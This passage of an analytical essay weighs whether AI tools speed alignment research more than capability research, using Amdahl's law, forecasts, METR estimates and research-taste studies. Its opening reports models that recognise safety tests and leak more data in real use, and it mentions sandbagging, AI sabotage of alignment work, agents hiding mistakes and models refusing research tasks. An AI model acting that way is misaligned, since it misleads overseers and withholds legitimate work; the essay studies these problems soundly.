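| Leaks measured by the harness | 2.8% | 1.5% |
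| Leaks in real use | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The newer model looks about twice as safe as the older one on the test, but it leaks more data in real use. A company that relied on the harness would record a gain in safety and calculate a positive D for a change that made the model less safe. Because newer models seem to recognise tests better, this error could grow as models become more capable.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences, or might deliberately do poorly in a test of dangerous abilities. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the effect depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking. Models that believed they were in a test of their abilities were more likely to comply with a request. Making a model mention tests less often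 is therefore a poor goal in itself. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

A harness is still good at showing that a model can fail in a particular way. If an agent steals a password in a sandbox, its developer has a problem to investigate, even if the agent may have guessed that the password was fake. A clean result is weaker evidence, especially when the test is easy to recognise. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report how recognisable each safety test is alongside its results. Their software works with any test written for Inspect, so this would take little extra effort.

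Making the tests more realistic is harder. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still influenced the ratings. Every judging model, including those from other companies, rated transcripts from Claude models as more genuine. The researchers recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test, but a company may not have any before it releases the first model of a new family.

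## Whether tools speed up alignment research more than capability research

A funder who pays for better harnesses or AI research assistants usually can't choose who benefits. Safety teams and capability teams both train models, examine their activations and score their answers, so they can use many of the same tools. A tool still helps one group more if it speeds up a larger share of that group's work, or if the other group already has something just as good.

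### Amdahl's law

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and a tool makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and is 3.6 times as fast. If the tool helps with only 50 days of the work, the project takes 55 days and is 1.8 times as fast.

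The table assumes that p is 0.8 for capability research and 0.5 for alignment research. D here compares the speed of the two kinds of research, which is only a rough guide to how safe or capable the resulting systems are.

| Speed-up of the work the tool helps with | Capability research | Alignment research | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| 10 times | 3.57 | 1.82 | −0.68 |
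| 100 times | 4.81 | 1.98 | −0.89 |

On these assumptions, better tools make the imbalance worse, because they can make alignment research at most twice as fast but capability research almost five times as fast. But both values of p are invented, and swapping them would make every D positive. Nobody seems to have measured p for either kind of research.

One alignment researcher's estimates give some idea of how much p can vary. The researcher first wrote that better tooling alone could make their work three to five times as fast. At the time, they were trying small variations of an algorithm on toy models, with runs that took less than an hour and gave fairly concrete scores. After they moved to real models, runs took more than three hours, the scores were less clear, and more of the work was thinking about which variation to try. The researcher then expected 6 to 12 months of work on tools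 to speed up their work only 1.5 to 2 times.

If the tools made the work they helped with ten times as fast, these estimates imply that p fell from 74–89 percent to 37–56 percent. The estimates are one person's guesses, but the research agenda was the same throughout, so p may depend as much on a project's stage as on whether the project is about safety.

The law also explains why the amount of code a laboratory writes is a poor measure of its progress. Thomas Kwa of METR applied similar reasoning to figures Anthropic published about its own coding in 2026. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every idea needs a fixed amount of each. Instant coding would then at most double the number of ideas they test. If their code output rises eightfold, they must be writing more code for each idea or have sped up the other work too. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues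 disagree with his assumptions.

### Why capability research could gain more

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which kinds of research AI will speed up first. Its author chose five areas of safety research and five of capability research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. These ratings were then averaged with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with more weight on the author's ratings. A higher rating means AI can speed up the area more easily. The overall averages were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capability.

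The last three columns below are calculated from the published ratings and weights. The final column shows how much each factor adds to capability's 1.24-point lead.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Effect on the lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
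| Little risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Capability research's largest advantage is faster feedback. An engineer who tries to make training cheaper can soon see whether the cost has fallen, and an AI system can practise on the same problem thousands of times. An alignment researcher with a theory about how models learn to deceive people may wait years to find out whether it is right.

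But compute limits cancel most of capability research's advantage. Researchers waiting for a large training run gain little from an assistant that writes code faster, and in the forecast, compute limits capability research much more. Capability research still comes out ahead because most of the smaller factors also favour it. The compute factor would need more than twice its current weight to reverse the result.

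The ratings are opinions, and the author spent only about a week on the forecast. The 1.24-point lead also can't be converted into a speed-up, so it doesn't give us D. The differences within each group are larger than the difference between them. Alignment theory scored 4.04 and tests for dangerous abilities scored 5.93, while improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, fell between them at 5.37. Funding tools for dangerous-capability tests is therefore a different bet from funding tools for theory.

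A commenter on the forecast thought that task length would eventually give alignment research an advantage. Capability researchers who want to know whether a change has made an AI system better at week-long tasks have to run it on such tasks or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Many alignment experiments could still take minutes or hours. The commenter accepted that this doesn't apply to work on making training cheaper.

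The same commenter thought the author should have treated sabotage as two separate cases. If AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, they may deliberately do poor work on alignment, and capability research will pull far ahead. If they don't, alignment and capability research could advance at a similar pace. The author agreed that a more sophisticated model should separate the cases, but found that removing the sabotage factor did not change the conclusion. On the published ratings, removing it would shrink capability's lead from 1.24 to 0.94 points.

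Capability laboratories also have more compute to run AI assistants. A safety team might run ten assistants while a laboratory runs a thousand. By Amdahl's law, the extra compute matters most when p, the share of the work that assistants speed up, is high. Speeding up that share by 100 times instead of 10 raises the overall gain from 3.6 to 4.8 times if p is 0.8, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 times if p is 0.5.

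### Why alignment research could gain more

A tool can favour safety simply because large laboratories don't need it. Suppose a new tool makes any team that lacks one 20 percent faster. Independent safety teams gain the full 20 percent, while the large laboratories, which have already built their own, gain 1 percent. D is then ln 1.2 − ln 1.01, or 0.17, even though the tool would help both groups equally if neither already had one.

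This argument works best for tools that companies have little reason to build. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers and interpretability for 24 percent. Only one paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can test safety methods on them. None was mainly about risks from AI systems interacting or about controlling AI systems that people don't trust.

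Delaney and colleagues also considered why a company might pay for each kind of research. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at answering requests, so companies would want it even if they cared little about safety.

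They expected companies to have little reason to do more in three areas: model organisms, risks from interacting systems, and designs that are safe from the start. The prediction about model organisms may already be out of date, since Anthropic has trained a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find. The review also couldn't count unpublished work. But asking what companies would pay for anyway is a sensible way for a funder to choose between tools.

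Data made to train AI systems for alignment research could also help. The field has fewer published examples for these systems to learn from, so the automation forecast recommends that alignment researchers publish their working notes, failed experiments and recorded discussions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect good datasets to stay useful longer than software built around one model. They cite older automatic translation tools, which deep learning made obsolete.

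They also take seriously the worry that the market would soon produce the same tool anyway, so the funder's money would achieve little. They reply that the market might take a year or two to catch up, and that even a short lead can matter at a crucial time. This is plausible for alignment tools, which have few paying customers, but less convincing for a general coding assistant, which most software companies want.

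The forecast also suggests that companies could let safety researchers use a new model for a month before applying it to capability research. If the model doubles the speed of research, a safety team that uses it all year does work that would have taken 24 months without it, and a capability team that starts a month later does 23 months' worth. That direct gain of about 4 percent is modest, but the head start might be worth much more if the safety team uses it to find a serious problem in the model itself.

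### Whether the gains stay with safety

Some people in AI safety want to make models better at the skills that alignment research needs most, such as reasoning about conceptual questions that have no answer key. Critics reply that poor judgement on such questions also holds back capability research, so models that improved greatly at them might also get better at inventing new architectures. They point to the discovery that models reason better when a prompt tells them to think step by step. This seemingly small trick helped with many kinds of problem and encouraged new training methods.

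Defenders of the idea answer that some skills are narrow. A speaker of Ainu, a rare language of Japan, could make models much better at Ainu without noticeably speeding up AI research. Moral philosophy might be similar. They also argue that companies already spend enormous sums on improving models' general ability, so a small outside project is unlikely to add much.

The critics doubt that three claims can all be true: that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, that conceptual reasoning overlaps with capability research, and that companies have already taken all the easy gains in capability. A defender can avoid this problem by choosing skills that overlap little with capability research. Datasets for one narrow task therefore seem safer to develop than new training techniques, which a company can apply to anything.

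AIs that are better at research would also help alignment less if people couldn't trust their work. Suppose an AI assistant does 80 percent of a 100-day project ten times as fast, but people then have to spend 20 days checking its work. The project takes 48 days instead of 28, so the speed-up falls from 3.6 times to 2.1 times. Capability researchers have to check results too, but they can often do so by measuring whether the new model is better.

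The timing of a gain may matter as much as its size. The "safety tax" is the amount people need to spend on safety to keep a technology safe, and it rises if AI automates capability research before alignment research. The tax might be highest for systems somewhat more capable than people, because weaker systems can do less harm and researchers may have found reliable safety methods before much stronger systems arrive. If so, a tool that helps alignment research during the period when AI is at that level is worth more than one with the same D a decade earlier. But nobody knows when that period will begin, and it could be very short if progress is fast enough.

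Opinions about which technologies are protective can also change. When Bostrom proposed differential development in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also mentions missile shields, which protect a country from attack but may make it more willing to attack first. He therefore recommends that several independent groups regularly re-evaluate any technology that people support for safety reasons. A funder could do this for a tool by checking each year who uses it and for what.

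Nielsen also objects to the assumption that the cure for technology is more technology. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. If he is right, some of the money for alignment tools might do more good if spent on developing and enforcing rules.

### What current measurements cover

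The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is about capability, and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

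If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. AI has therefore made capability progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. D is zero only if AI has also made alignment research about 1.7 times as fast. METR's headline estimate doesn't cover alignment research.

The estimate for capability is also uncertain. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR found that scores rose only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

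The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This suggests that p, the share of work that tools speed up, is high for capability research at Anthropic. If much of the work were still slow, it would eventually hold back the rest. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

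Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are easy to collect but may be an unreliable way to compare the two fields. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

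Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI systems choose experiments. They did this on eight research tasks, as follows:

1. They gave a researcher, who was either a person or an AI model, a problem and up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.
2. The researcher described an experiment in words.
3. A separate AI model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Nobody told it whether the researcher was human.
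4. The researcher used the result to choose the next experiment.
5. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much processor time each researcher needed to reach the same score.

The comparison for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. A result that took the best expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. If experiments took up half of a project's time and only the experiments sped up, the whole project would go about 1.4 times as fast.

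Most of the tasks seem closer to capability than to safety. They included choosing training data, training language models and fine-tuning them, though one topic was making models resist prompts designed to break their safety training. Two of the newest models refused one of the eight tasks, but Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, so we can't tell which. Refusals could be a particular problem for safety researchers, who often have to write harmful prompts to test a defence.

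The most useful result for alignment comes from a smaller experiment in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the best experts to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the scoring method. But one would expect a loss of this size if AI depends on clear feedback, which alignment research often lacks.

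The models also had trouble judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A capability team might discover that a gain wasn't real when a larger run fails to show it, but a safety team may not learn that a defence doesn't work until somebody breaks it.

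In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge safety research proposals. They showed each model 92 pairs of proposals and counted how often it preferred the same one as experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent range for the model is about 50 to 70 percent, so it may have been little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent.

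The human researchers had an advantage over the models because they talked through their disagreements and revised their scores, which the models could not do. A commenter pointed this out in the online discussion of *TASTE*. A reply confirmed it and added that, before talking, the researchers had agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would turn out better.

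Anthropic has also built an automated researcher for one alignment problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. That problem suits automation because a program can score the result. Baig and colleagues note that many questions in safety research have no such score. No published trial seems to compare alignment teams with and without AI tools, so nobody can measure D yet.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

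A programmer can usually find out what a program is supposed to do. The seL4 team could prove its kernel correct because it had a specification to check the code against, and investigators could examine even the flawed requirements for the 737 MAX because they were written down. Alignment has no agreed specification. People disagree about what an AI system should do, and the researchers in *TASTE* at first couldn't agree on which proposals were worth pursuing. A tool can check a model's behaviour against a list of rules, but a model that follows every rule may still do something its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

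Testing also works differently for AI models than for ordinary software, because some models can tell tests from real use and behave differently in each. A fault in a brake controller that appears on the test bench should also appear on the road under the same conditions. Running twice as many tests will therefore usually help a software team catch more errors, but a safety team that does the same may learn mostly how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

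Aviation regulators also require a minimum amount of checking, no matter which tools a company uses. No regulator sets a comparable technical standard for alignment, so when a safety tool saves an AI company time, the company can spend all of that time making its next model more capable.

Customers provide some of the missing pressure. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" that works well when a danger is obvious and harms the people who buy the product. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen thinks the loop works poorly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people. An AI company will soon hear from customers if its coding agent deletes their files, but it may hear nothing if the agent is slightly too willing to hide its mistakes.

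The software evidence is still useful where these differences matter less. A safety team's tools can have ordinary defects, and code review and automated tests should catch them as well as they do in any other program. As in software, a team that finds more problems in a model may have a worse model or a better tool.

### How to measure the effect of a tool grant

A funder could measure D by giving the same tool to both kinds of team at different times:

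1. Recruit 20 alignment teams and 20 capability teams with similar experience, staff and computing budgets.
2. Within each field, pair the teams that are most alike. Toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the tool now and which gets it in six months.
3. Before anyone gets the tool, have every team list its planned projects and say what would count as success.
4. After six months, ask outside experts to score the results without knowing which teams had the tool.
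5. Continue for at least a year, because early gains may fade, as they did in the projects that adopted Cursor.

The experts need outcomes they can check. Alignment teams could look for problems the organisers planted in a model, and the experts could count how many each team finds. Capability teams could try to reach a fixed score with less computing power. Every alignment team should test the same models, because many safety scores rise with a model's general ability, and a team with a more capable model could appear to have a better tool.

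D is then the average gain in log output for alignment teams minus the average gain for capability teams. If the tool raised output by 30 percent in alignment and 20 percent in capability, D would be ln 1.3 − ln 1.2, or 0.08.

Forty teams would be far too few to detect that. If the logarithm of output varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that many teams produce at least 1.6 times the average, the 95 percent range for D would be about 0.6 in either direction. Careful pairing would narrow the range, but probably not enough to detect the difference.

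The funder could measure speed more precisely by randomising tasks as well. Each team would do 20 short tasks, tossing a coin to decide which ones to do with the tool. If the logarithm of the time per task has a standard deviation of 0.6 within a team, and the tool helps all the teams in a field about equally, the range shrinks to about 0.17 in either direction. That is still too wide to detect a D of 0.08, but narrow enough to easily detect the −0.68 in the Amdahl's law example. The staggered comparison would still be worth running, because short tasks can't show whether a tool helps people choose better problems.

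The trial would also miss teams that adopt the tool later. If the funder releases it to the public, a large laboratory might gain more from it than all 40 teams together. The funder should track who uses the tool after release and ask what they would have used otherwise. If most new users are capability teams that had nothing similar, the funder could restrict later versions to safety teams or stop funding new versions.

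The full trial could cost $7.3 million, assuming 800 runs at about $9,100 each, the cost of an expert run in TasteVal. But a funder who can't afford to equip every team at once can still choose the order by lottery, which costs almost nothing and lets the teams still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison group.
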